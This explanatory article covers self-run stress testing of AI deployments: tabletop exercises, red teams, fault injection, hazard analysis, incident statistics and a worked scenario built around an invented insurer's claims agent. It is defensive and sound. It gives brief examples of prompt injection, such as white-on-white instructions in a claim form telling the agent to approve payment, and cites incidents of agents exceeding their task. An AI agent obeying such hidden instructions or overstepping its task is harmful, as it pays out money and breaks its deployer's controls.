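# Stress Testing AI Deployments Without a Regulator: How the Exercises Are Run and What They Reveal

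## What a self-run AI stress test is

A self-run AI stress test is an exercise in which an organisation puts an AI system that it uses or supplies under severe conditions, such as an attack, a run of errors or an outage, and watches how the system and the people around it cope. No regulator orders, attends or grades the exercise. The term is familiar from finance, where central banks set stress tests for the firms they supervise. The Bank of England describes its tests in *Stress testing* as a way to find out whether banks, insurers and clearing houses are "prepared for the worst".

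Two groups of companies were preparing in this way in the autumn of 2026. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for the news site Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" in "preparedness exercises", and that it does not regard those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the planning is political. The executives expect public anger and a rush to legislate after the first disaster, and they want to brief members of Congress beforehand.

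Two weeks later, *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reported that the largest US banks were also planning for a catastrophe. The banks worry less about Congress than about how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep working through a large-scale attack. Before this planning, the major banks had used early trials of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, to understand what such an attack might look like.

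Neither Curi nor Mills reported any results. No company has released the recovery times it measured in these exercises, or a weakness that it found and fixed. Outsiders know that the planning happens and roughly what it covers, but they cannot tell whether it left any company better prepared. Both cases concern what people would do after a disaster, and nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone put a working AI system under strain. Other exercises test the system directly.

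### Terms

An organisation tests a deployment, which is an AI system in actual use together with its tools, data, users, supervisors and suppliers. UK financial firms already use AI to process insurance claims, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*, so an invented insurer can serve as the example. Its deployment consists of a language model rented from an AI company, the software that connects the model to the claims database and the payment system, the customers who send in forms and photographs, and the claims handlers who supervise the results. The insurer is the deployer and the AI company is the provider. A model that behaves well in the provider's laboratory can still do damage once the insurer lets it make payments.

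That power makes the invented insurer's system an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, files or payments, as well as producing text. The insurer's agent reads a claim for a broken window, checks the policy and sends £300 to the customer's bank account, whereas a chatbot that explains a policy to a customer only produces text.

The cheapest way to rehearse a failure is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which the people responsible work through a simulated incident without touching live systems. OpenAI's description of its preparedness exercises fits this definition. At the invented insurer, the head of claims, a lawyer and the head of IT might spend a morning discussing what to do if the agent has paid one claim 300 times overnight, and deciding who may switch it off. In a live drill, people carry out the response instead of describing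 it. The insurer switches off the agent one afternoon, the handlers settle the queue by hand, and somebody times them. The drill might show that half the handlers no longer have a working password for the old claims screen, a problem that could go unnoticed in a discussion where everyone agrees that the handlers would take over within the hour.

A red team is a group of people assigned to attack a system or plan to find its weaknesses. Two of the insurer's security staff might send in a claim form that contains an instruction to the agent to approve the payment, written in white text on a white background. Fault injection means deliberately causing ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a failed connection, to see how a system responds. In a test copy of the system, an engineer could cut the link to the policy database for ten minutes and see whether the agent stops and asks for help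 or guesses what the policy covers.

Benchmarks, audits and routine monitoring often go by names similar to "stress test", but they are different activities. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare it with other models, and it usually excludes any particular deployer's tools, staff and suppliers. An audit checks an organisation's records and controls against a written standard, and an auditor can finish one without any failure, real or simulated. In routine monitoring, people watch for problems during ordinary operation, whereas the people running a stress test cause problems on purpose.

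OpenAI uses software to alert staff when one of its own agents appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A stress test of this arrangement would stage a dangerous-looking action at three on a Sunday morning and time how long staff take to pause it. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before AI models broke into the startup Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. That claim concerns when the alert would have gone out, and only a drill can measure how quickly a tired engineer would have responded and whether he or she would have dared to stop the agents.

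### The trust gap and the resilience gap

These exercises can expose two shortfalls. The trust gap is the difference between how much people rely on a system, supplier or colleague and how much their tested behaviour justifies that reliance. The resilience gap is the difference between how quickly and fully a service must recover and how quickly and fully it recovers in an exercise. To measure recovery, an organisation needs a standard, usually an impact tolerance, which is the longest interruption or largest harm it has decided it can accept for a service.

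Suppose the invented insurer lets its agent pay claims of up to £2,000 with no human check, because managers believe the agent catches 95% of forged repair invoices. The insurer has also set an impact tolerance of four hours for an interruption to claims payments. A red team submits 50 forged invoices and the agent catches 30 of them, or 60%. The managers overestimated the catch rate by 35 percentage points, which is a trust gap. In a drill the same week, the handlers take over from the agent and restore payments in three hours, which is within the tolerance, so the insurer has no resilience gap.

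The results could as easily be reversed. The agent might catch 48 of the 50 forgeries, or 96%, and on this evidence the managers' reliance on it would be sound. But when engineers cut the connection to the provider, payments might take 30 hours to resume, 26 hours beyond the tolerance, because the insurer has moved its experienced handlers to other work.

The distinction matters because the two insurers need different fixes. The insurer that needs 30 hours to recover lacks a fallback, meaning the people, rules or second system that take over when the AI system stops or fails. A more accurate model would not shorten its recovery. The insurer whose agent pays 20 forged invoices out of 50 has to improve the agent or rely on it less, for instance by having a person check every payment above £500. A fast fallback would not help there, since nobody would have a reason to switch the agent off until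 the money had gone.

A trust gap can also mean relying on an agent too little. If handlers recheck every decision of an agent that is nearly always right, the insurer pays for the work twice. Exercises can test trust in people and organizations as well as software. For example, the insurer's recovery plan may assume that the provider will telephone within an hour of an outage, and an exercise can check whether it does.

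### Who orders, who attends, who grades

Whether an exercise is self-run depends on who orders it, who attends, and who grades it with the power to impose consequences. At the invented insurer, the board's risk committee orders the exercise, staff and a few invited consultants attend, and the insurer grades the results itself. If the agent does badly, managers can lower its payment limit or do nothing. A regulator can require action, as US supervisors did after the 2009 bank stress tests when they made the weaker banks raise capital.

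In Britain, the pressure for official AI tests has come largely from Parliament. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the consumer regulator, to begin AI-specific stress tests. The aim was to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee cannot order such tests itself because, as the law firm HFW pointed out, it has no power to impose legal obligations. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident, Claims Journal reported. The committee also accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank's deputy governor, Breeden, rejected that description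 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

The Bank has since moved some way towards the committee's position. In July its governor, Bailey (2026), wrote to Hillier that the Bank was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests. He expected those tests to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through the technology suppliers they share. In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a frontier AI scenario, built around the most capable current models. The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to incidents and restore their services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of the financial firms that responded expected frontier AI's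 hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

This test is official on all three counts, although firms may decline to take part. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, the Bank chooses the scenario, invites the most important firms in rotation, and reports to its own Financial Policy Committee. Organisations outside its supervision may join as observers and advisers. The Bank calls the test exploratory, but the results can still lead to policy changes. After a 2022 exercise on corrupted data in a retail payments scheme, the Committee revised its impact tolerance for payments, a sector-wide standard that no self-run test could have changed.

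The Bank also publishes what it learns, but only as themes. Bailey told Hillier that he could not disclose what supervisors know about individual firms' preparedness. Outsiders therefore learn far more about the sector from the Bank's tests than from the exercises at OpenAI or the US banks, but hardly more about any one company.

For a firm that already uses an agent, the official tests are also slow and focus on other risks. The Bank launched its 2026 test, on the failure of a cloud computing provider, in April and will publish findings in summer 2027. At the same pace, findings on frontier AI would appear in summer 2028. The frontier AI scenario, as Business Quarter describes it, concerns cyber incidents and the disruption that follows them. It would not establish whether the £2,000 limit on one insurer's claims agent is appropriate. The market shocks that worried the Treasury Committee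 may also require a separate exercise. AI turmoil was one option for the Bank's next system-wide scenario, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), but the Bank had not made a decision as of October.

The Group of Seven (G7) advanced economies also have plans, at an earlier stage. After a meeting in Bangkok in October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that G7 finance ministries and central banks would hold joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks against the financial system (Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*). The official communiqué said only that ministers had discussed the risk and ways to strengthen "collective preparedness", which the news agency Radiocor took as partial confirmation of the drills (*G7*). Officials had announced no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans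 Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The authorities would themselves be rehearsing in these drills, as they would in an exercise that the Bank of England scheduled for December 2026 on how financial authorities coordinate when several AI incidents happen at once. Both belong with the official tests, since public authorities order them, attend them and judge the outcome.

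Many real exercises are partly official and partly private. US banks, for example, must do scenario planning because, as Mills noted, it is required of critical infrastructure providers, including financial ones. But if a bank writes the scenario, chooses the participants and grades the result, the exercise has most of the strengths and weaknesses of a self-run test. The legal requirement ensures that some planning takes place, but it does little to ensure that the scenario is hard unless a supervisor later asks to read the record.

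The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a British industry body, has closer ties to regulators because the Bank of England chairs it jointly with the trade association UK Finance. In October 2026 the group simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider. Firms that take part in its exercises rehearse alongside their own supervisor, although nobody grades them. The supervisor's presence may make firms take the exercise more seriously, but it may also make them slower to admit what went wrong.

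A government host without regulatory powers changes the exercise less. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency invites AI companies to a tabletop exercise, officials attend and may shape the scenario, but the companies come by choice and the agency cannot fine them for performing poorly. The consequences are close to those of a self-run exercise, except that government officials see how the companies perform. The White House's voluntary model-review framework is a similar case. Under it, the federal government can get up to 30 days of early access to new AI models, as Axios reported in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Companies choose whether to let officials test their models, but those that do show the models' weaknesses to a government that may one day write binding rules for them.

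## Choosing what to test and how

An AI deployment can go wrong in more ways than anyone has time to rehearse, so an organisation has to choose. People who choose by habit test whatever their tools already test. A security team that owns attack software will run attacks, while the outage plan may sit untried for years. It is better to start from the service that customers need and work back:

1. Name the service that must not fail.
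2. Set its impact tolerance.
3. Map what the AI system depends on: the model provider, the cloud company, data, tools and human reviewers.
4. List the assumptions that would have to be false for serious harm to occur.
5. Rank them.
6. For each assumption near the top, pick the exercise that could prove it false.

The invented insurer receives 4,000 claims a day. Its agent settles 3,400 of them, and staff settle the other 600, mostly disputed claims and those above the agent's £2,000 limit. The service that must not fail is the payment of valid claims. The agent is only one way to provide it, and customers do not mind whether software or a person pays them.

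The insurer's tolerance for an interruption to payments is four hours, but that figure is hard to use until managers define "restored". Staff who normally settle 600 claims a day cannot suddenly settle 4,000, so the managers count payments as restored once urgent claims, about 500 a day, are going through again. They accept a growing backlog of the rest. They also decide that somebody must stop the agent before it makes more than £100,000 in wrong payments. At an average of £300 a claim, the agent pays out about £1 million a day. If it works around the clock, a fault that paid every claim twice would exceed the limit in under two and a half hours. A fault that added 10% to every payment would take about a day, and no single payment would look odd.

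The insurer maps the dependencies by following one claim from form to payment. The agent needs the provider's model, a cloud company's computers, the policy database, the payment system and a bank. The map also includes the handlers, who check a sample of the agent's payments each day. While drawing it, the insurer finds that the old claims screen handlers would use in an emergency runs in the same cloud as the agent, so one outage would disable both.

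### Finding assumptions with STPA

Listing the assumptions is the hardest step, because people seldom notice what they take for granted. Hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, can help. Engineers in aviation and other high-risk fields use a form of it called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It starts from the premise that accidents can happen even when no part has failed, as Leveson and Thomas explain in *STPA Handbook* (2018). In one of their examples, car ferries in Washington state came to a standstill because the rental cars on board would not start. The rental company had fitted the cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, as they did on the ferries.

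*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps, beginning with a list of the losses to prevent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests finding these losses by asking what each affected person values and then taking the opposite of each value. In its hypothetical example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting to make room for a clinic appointment and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. The user loses privacy even though nobody attacked the agent. The insurer's customers value privacy and prompt payment, and its owners value their money, so the losses are leaked data, late payment of valid claims and payments the insurer does not owe.

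Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. At the insurer, managers set the agent's limits, handlers can pause it, and the agent instructs the payment system. The payment system sends confirmations back to the agent, and the handlers receive samples of the agent's payments.

The third step is to take each instruction on the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe. Falzone and Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an account of how Google's reliability engineers use STPA, list four possibilities. For the instruction "pay this claim", they are:

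- The agent does not pay a valid claim.
- It pays the wrong amount or the wrong person.
- It pays at the wrong time or in the wrong order, for instance before checking the policy.
- It stops too soon or continues too long, for instance by paying a weekly hotel bill after the customer has moved back home.

Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The agent may behave wrongly, its information may be wrong or missing, or the payment system may never receive its instruction or may mishandle it. Suppose a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The agent, which retries failed payments, pays again. Both systems did what their designers intended, but the designers had assumed that a missing confirmation meant the payment had failed. The analysts can now add that assumption to the list.

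Google suffered an outage of this kind in 2021. A program that trims unused computing quotas received a far too low usage figure for one service and, as designed, calculated a smaller quota. Engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received notice of the pending cut. Falzone and Sloss found that engineers often understand the instructions a system issues better than the information it bases them on.

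They report that each analysis at Google took weeks of engineering time, and that together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios before any of them led to an outage. Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons they refer to, STPA found every scenario that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. These reports are encouraging, but they come from the method's developers and from engineers who had adopted it, and they do not show how many of the scenarios would ever have occurred.

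In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an AI coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The analysis highlighted a problem that tests of the model alone would not reveal: a stop command can arrive too late because approval takes time or a warning sits in a queue. STPA was less suited to finding gradual decline, such as when exceptions to the rules pile up and staff remove alarms that have never caught anything. The researchers found this decline with a different method, which examines how ordinary work varies. The invented insurer's managers, for example, might raise the agent's limit from £500 to £1,000 and then to £2,000, each time for a good reason and without the decision looking unsafe.

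STPA also depends on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different lists from the same material. They did not rank their own hazards because they had no data on how often each might occur. An insurer that finishes an STPA may have dozens of scenarios and not know which to test first.

### The six-component model

*From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a six-part red-teaming model for boards deciding whether to approve a major AI plan. The red team tests whether the AI serves the organisation's mission, maps the plan's assumptions, stresses its dependencies, puts its finances under pressure, checks its legal obligations and traces who is accountable. Three of these parts help in choosing exercises.

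The assumption map produces a register in which each entry states something that must be true, what depends on it, how good the evidence is, who is responsible for that evidence, and what observation would show the assumption to be false. The last field is the most useful to a test planner because it describes the result to look for. The insurer might write, "Staff can pay urgent claims without the agent. False if urgent payments have not resumed after four hours." Janssen grades the evidence as tested, documented, inferred from similar cases, merely asserted, contradicted or unknown.

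In the dependency test, the team uses contracts and technical maps to build a scenario in which one supplier fails, or several fail at once, and asks whether the organisation could recover or switch. This would show that the insurer's agent and its emergency claims screen use the same cloud. The accountability map records who can explain, intervene in, override, approve and correct a decision. When the insurer's red team asks who may switch the agent off at night, the heads of claims and IT name each other.

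A team using the model can find problems of money, contracts and authority that an engineer's diagram can easily leave out. It would probably miss the lost confirmation, because the model doesn't require the team to follow instructions and replies step by step. The model's rule on independence is useful. A board committee commissions the work, and managers may correct factual errors but not soften the findings.

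Janssen presents the model as a design that still needs empirical validation. He suggests applying it to past failures and having several reviewers grade the same assumptions separately to see whether they agree. For now, the insurer can use the register as a convenient form, but it has no evidence that the full model finds more than an ordinary risk review would.

### Attacks or accidents

Anyone ranking the list has to decide how much weight to give malicious scenarios. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies and runs tabletop exercises on AI failures, analysed 169 media-reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) reports that 95% of them involved no attacker. Taken at face value, that figure would justify spending almost the whole testing budget on accidents.

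The 95% figure is a poor guide to the risks of a claims agent in 2026 because the data end before companies began to give language models access to email and payments on a large scale. Incident databases also depend on news coverage, so they miss unreported cases and include too many large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) adds that journalists favour incidents that grab attention. A company that loses money to a forged claim may never discover it, and has good reason to keep quiet if it does. But an overpayment corrected by a telephone call will not make the news either, so it is hard to say whether the 95% is too high or too low.

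Newer data from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, look different, with automated labels marking 560 incidents as unintentional and 416 as intentional. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*. But many of the intentional cases have little to do with attacks on a deployment, because the label also covers people who use AI to harm others, such as a swindler with a cloned voice. Fraud and manipulation account for 193 incidents in the database. Hoffmann counts such misuse separately from attacks on AI systems. Only the attacks bear directly on whether the insurer's agent would resist a malicious claim form.

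For agents, the evidence again points more towards accidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, 72 of which happened in the wild. Of these, 62 had no attacker, and only two involved prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads). But prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks in the catalogue that people had only demonstrated. Common accidents across the whole catalogue included agents going beyond their task or acting on the wrong file, recipient or amount.

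Test suites can instead focus on attacks and miss failures that occur without one. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compared their 487 records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. An attacker triggers every InjecAgent test, but the registry contains 92 safety failures that involved no adversary. A deployer that ran only InjecAgent would not test for any of those 92 failures.

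Even the newer counts cannot be turned into probabilities. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw totals mix up how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. In the *Replication* catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but much of that rise may reflect wider use of agents. The insurer's own records of complaints and reversed payments are a better guide. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that deployers can collect full data on their own systems, although they have little incentive to share it.

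The insurer should therefore test both attacks and accidents. The agent data are a strong reason not to test only attacks, but ignoring attacks would still be unsafe. A fraudster who finds a claim form that works will send it repeatedly until somebody stops him, while most accidents will not recur in this way. The cause often matters less when people rehearse their response, because the insurer has to stop payments to a wrong account whether the agent obeyed a hidden instruction or misread a digit.

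To avoid making up probabilities, the insurer keeps every assumption whose failure could breach an impact tolerance and ranks those with the weakest evidence first.

### What deployers in Singapore chose to test

Some deployers have already had to make these choices with outside help. In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, and its non-profit subsidiary launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The government side required each application to be live or about to go live, and required an outside firm to test the whole application, not just the underlying model. The deployers therefore did not run the pilot entirely by themselves, but each decided which risks mattered most to it.

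The choice of what to test and how depended on what the AI was used for. Changi General Hospital worried about wrong facts and wrong follow-up advice in summaries of medical reports. Standard Chartered, a bank, worried that AI-drafted emails to wealthy clients would break the rules on investment advice. Checkmate, which runs a scam-checking service, worried that attackers might trick the service into calling a fraudulent message genuine. Across the pilot, the most common concerns were accuracy and robustness, compliance with existing rules, and offensive or harmful content.

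The testers then had to choose a measure, test data and a way of judging the answers. For Changi Airport's virtual assistant, one measure was the share of refused questions that it should have answered. Testers seldom used standard benchmarks except for harmful content, and usually relied on data made for the application. Few deployers had enough historical data, so testers often had to create their own. The testing firm Resaro, for example, took 100 ordinary queries from the financial crime software company Tookitaki and introduced missing values and numerical errors. Testers used language models as judges in 14 cases and human reviewers in 13, often together.

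The participants found that deciding what to test took real work, even with a specialist's help. Twelve of the 17 applications had a person in the loop, yet none of the participants' measures that the AI Verify Foundation gives as examples assesses whether that person catches mistakes or how fast the service recovers from an outage. The pilot's rules limited it to technical testing, which may explain the omission. Singapore has since turned the pilot into a continuing programme, according to the OECD, and has drafted voluntary guidelines. These initially covered four risks, all concerning what an application produces or discloses, or how well it withstands attack (*What's next?*).

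### Matching questions to exercises

An AI claims agent could pass every test of its answers and still leave customers unpaid for a week. No single exercise tests everything, and different questions need different exercises.

| Question | Exercise | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Tabletop exercise | Gaps in authority, contacts and plans | Whether people can do what they describe |
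| Can someone subvert it? | Attack by a red team | Harmful actions that an outsider can cause | Ordinary errors, and attacks nobody thought of |
| What does it do when something breaks? | Fault injection | Whether the system stops, retries or guesses | Whether staff respond well |
| Do people notice? | Seeded errors | How many mistakes reviewers catch, and how soon | Whether they can restore the service |
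| Can staff stop and replace it? | Live drill | The real time to stop, take over and recover | Rare causes that the drill does not stage |

A seeded error is a known mistake that testers place among an AI system's outputs to see whether human reviewers catch it.

The invented insurer can now write a one-page test plan. The plan starts with the service, which is paying valid claims, and its two tolerances: urgent payments must resume within four hours, and wrong payments must not exceed £100,000. It then lists five assumptions, starting with the one that has the weakest evidence.

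| Assumption | Evidence now | Exercise | Result that proves it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on duty at any hour may switch the agent off | Contradicted: two managers name each other | Tabletop exercise on a fault at 3 a.m. | Participants cannot agree on one person |
| A lost confirmation never causes a second payment | Unknown | Fault injection: drop 200 confirmations in a test copy | The agent pays any claim twice |
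| Staff can pay urgent claims if the cloud fails | Asserted | Live drill without the agent or the old claims screen | Urgent payments have not resumed after four hours |
| Handlers notice overpayments before losses reach £100,000 | Asserted | Seeded errors: add 10% to 20 payments in the daily sample | No handler reports the pattern within a day |
| Text in a claim form cannot make the agent break the payment rules | Inferred from the provider's tests of the model | Attack: send 50 forms with hidden instructions to a test copy | The agent makes any payment that an instruction asks for |

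The tabletop exercise also happens first, because it takes only a morning and the insurer cannot run the live drill until it has settled who may switch off the agent. The managers should appoint someone before the exercise, since they already know that nobody clearly has the authority. The exercise can then test whether the appointment works.

The attack is last because the provider has already tested the model, though not with the insurer's forms and payment system. The plan does not test the tone of the agent's letters to customers, because a rude letter would be embarrassing but would not breach either tolerance, and ordinary quality checks can deal with it.

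The page also needs a rule for when to review the plan. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight while its monitors remain tuned to the old one. The insurer therefore reviews the plan whenever the provider replaces the model or managers propose raising the £2,000 limit.

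## Running a tabletop exercise

The first exercise in the invented insurer's plan, a tabletop on switching off the claims agent at 3 a.m., takes only a morning, but preparing such an exercise can take months. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) suggests at least three months in its planning package, according to *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2023). Outside firms typically charge $30,000 to $50,000, which is one reason many companies hold such exercises no more than twice a year. The insurer should need less time and money because it wants to test three decisions and can use its own staff.

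### Objectives and participants

A good objective names a decision that somebody has to make. "Improve our readiness for AI incidents" gives participants nothing to decide and observers nothing to mark. The insurer writes three objectives that people can visibly fail to meet:

- Within 30 minutes of the first report, a person with the authority to do so decides whether to stop the agent, restrict it or leave it running.
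- Within six hours, someone tells both the insurer's engineers and the provider which evidence to keep.
- Before the agent restarts, a named person decides what tests it must pass.

Everything else in the exercise has to serve one of these objectives. At the insurer, a ransom note from hackers would make the morning more exciting but test none of the three decisions. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, recommend using objectives as a filter. They drew 24 lessons from 25 exercises they ran on a web platform between October 2024 and March 2026. Designers who did not first ask what participants needed tended to write about their own interests. The 743 participants were mostly students, so the lessons on design probably carry over to a company better than the lessons on how people behave.

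The objectives also determine who must attend. The insurer invites the head of claims, a night-shift handler, the engineer who maintains the agent, a security specialist, a lawyer, a press officer, someone from the provider, and an executive authorized to stop the agent and accept the cost.

The engineer and the executive need to be in the room together, because stopping an AI system can do damage. Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents, describes customers who improvised and did more harm than the attacker (*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, 2026). Killing an agent can corrupt the records of other systems, and going back to an older model can break services that depend on the new one. If the insurer kills its agent halfway through a batch, the agent may pay some claims again when it restarts. The engineer may know about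 this risk, and the executive knows what a day without payments would cost.

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, has a sample table of responsibilities that a company can adapt. In the table, an AI engineer takes a model offline after consulting the legal team, and an incident commander is accountable for that step. The communications team handles public statements, for which the legal team is accountable. The insurer can fill in its own version before the exercise, then see whether people follow it. It would soon have to decide whether the engineer may take a model offline at 3 a.m. if no lawyer is available.

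Participants should play their real jobs in the exercise. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) lists giving one person several roles among the common weaknesses of tabletops. If the provider will not send anyone, a member of the insurer's staff can play the provider's support desk, promising only what is in the contract. Vykopal and colleagues found that teams of three worked best and that some people in larger groups stopped contributing. The insurer needs more than three participants, but the facilitator can split them into groups of three for a few minutes before a difficult decision.

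### Facilitator, recorder and scenario

The facilitator presents the scenario, answers questions about it, and releases the injects, which are new pieces of information that force participants to make a decision. If the engineer says she would check the payment log, the facilitator tells her what she would find there. If the insurer keeps no such log, the facilitator says so, and the missing log is recorded as a finding. Beyond the injects, the facilitator shares information only when someone asks for it, even if the planners prepared it in advance.

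Two observers from another department watch who hesitates, who gets interrupted, and whom people look at when a decision is due. A recorder keeps the decision log, which lists each decision, its time in the story, who made it, and what that person knew and assumed. One entry might read: "3.50 a.m. Night engineer leaves agent running. Knows of 68 overpayments. Assumes only the head of claims may stop it." The assumption is often the most useful part, because the insurer can add it to its register and test it.

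A scenario does not need an attacker or exotic technology. Brennen describes a 60-minute In-Q-Tel role-play in which officials are using a fictional deepfake detector to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is genuine, and a data scientist discovers that the detector is biased. The participants have to decide what to do about a tool they need but no longer fully trust. An hour may be too short for that. Vykopal and colleagues cite a series of six ransomware tabletops, each lasting 20 to 70 minutes. The 90 decision-makers who took part found the exercises valuable but wanted more time.

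Vykopal and colleagues found that the hardest part of designing an exercise was thinking about conditions, especially what happens if participants never take the expected step. Scenario writers tend to think of a sequence of events instead. Some exercises on the researchers' platform froze because a team missed an action the designer had considered obvious. The insurer's facilitator therefore needs two versions of the later injects, one for a group that has stopped the agent and one for a group that has not.

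### What changes for AI incidents

The cause of an AI failure, unlike that of a burst water pipe, may stay unknown for weeks, Brennen warns. She recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, saying what to do with the system during the investigation. In an exercise, the facilitator should withhold the cause until the end, because revealing it after an hour teaches participants to wait for it.

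Engineers may also be unable to reproduce the fault. A language model can give different answers to the same claim, and the provider may have changed the model since the error occurred. If a fault affects 2% of claims at random, an engineer who tries ten fresh claims has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98¹⁰). She would need to try 149 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

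After an incident, investigators need logs of the prompts and answers, the history of model versions, and the traces that show how an agent reached a decision. Saul's team finds that many customers lack these records, which nobody can recreate later. Saul suggests making analysts retrieve the evidence during a simulation, and a tabletop can include a small version of that test. The facilitator asks the engineer to open her laptop and find the exact prompt and model version behind one payment from last week. The group learns in ten minutes whether the evidence exists, and no live system is at risk because she only reads a log.

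The insurer rents its model, so the provider may have some of the evidence. Perhaps only the provider knows whether the model changed on Monday night. A readiness checklist from SANS, a security training organisation, covers a related case, in which a vendor's internal test breaches a customer's systems. Customers can use it to check whether their plan covers whom to call, what to request and what obligations they have to their own customers. The insurer needs the same answers for a faulty update, preferably before it signs the contract.

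### A worked example: the missing excess

Many of the invented insurer's policies have an excess of £500, the part of a loss that the customer bears. In the scenario, the agent fails to subtract the excess on 2% of its 3,400 daily claims. It therefore overpays 68 claims by a total of £34,000 a day, or about £1,417 an hour if claims flow evenly round the clock. The fault begins at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, and a handler notices it 24 hours later.

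The session opens at 9 a.m. with a 15-minute briefing, followed by six injects 20 minutes apart. By now the insurer has given the head of claims authority to stop the agent, and the second inject tests whether that is enough.

| Session time | Time in the story | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.15 | Wednesday, 3 a.m. | A night handler checks 100 payments and finds two that are £500 too high | Is this an incident, and whom does the handler wake? |
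| 9.35 | 3.20 a.m. | A search finds 68 such overpayments in 24 hours. The head of claims does not answer the phone | Who decides whether to stop the agent, restrict it or leave it running? |
| 9.55 | 5 a.m. | An engineer runs ten new claims through a test copy, and the agent pays all ten correctly | Does the clean test change the decision? |
| 10.15 | 8.30 a.m. | The provider confirms that it updated the model on Monday night, but it needs five working days to search its logs | What must both companies keep, and should the insurer return to the old model without knowing the cause? |
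| 10.35 | 10 a.m. | A customer boasts online about her extra £500, and a journalist calls | What does the insurer say, and will it ask for the money back? |
| 10.55 | 4 p.m. | At least 570 claims have joined the queue since the agent stopped. The sales director wants it back on tonight | What must the agent pass before it restarts, and who signs? |

If nobody has stopped the agent by noon in the scenario, the facilitator has the chief executive order it stopped so that the last inject still makes sense. Noon is nine hours after the handler noticed the fault. At £34,000 a day, that delay costs £12,750 and brings the total loss to £46,750. A group that stopped the agent within half an hour of detection would have lost about £700 in that time.

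The insurer should judge the group by how soon someone with authority made a decision, and on what information, because the scenario writer chose the size of the loss. The head of claims might defend letting the agent run for nine hours, since the loss is still well below the insurer's £100,000 tolerance for wrong payments, which this fault would take almost three days to reach. Stopping the agent would also have delayed about 142 customers an hour, nearly all of whom it would have paid correctly. But at 3 a.m. nobody knew that the error rate would stay at 2%. If the agent had begun paying every claim twice, at an average of £300 each, the same nine hours would have cost £382,500.

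The group may also find a compromise, such as holding every payment on a policy with a £500 excess until a handler has checked it. Most customers would still get their money on time. The hold only works if an engineer can set it up at four in the morning and enough handlers are available to check the payments. Saul recommends working out such options in advance, including what each would cost the business and the name of the person authorised to accept that cost.

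### The debrief

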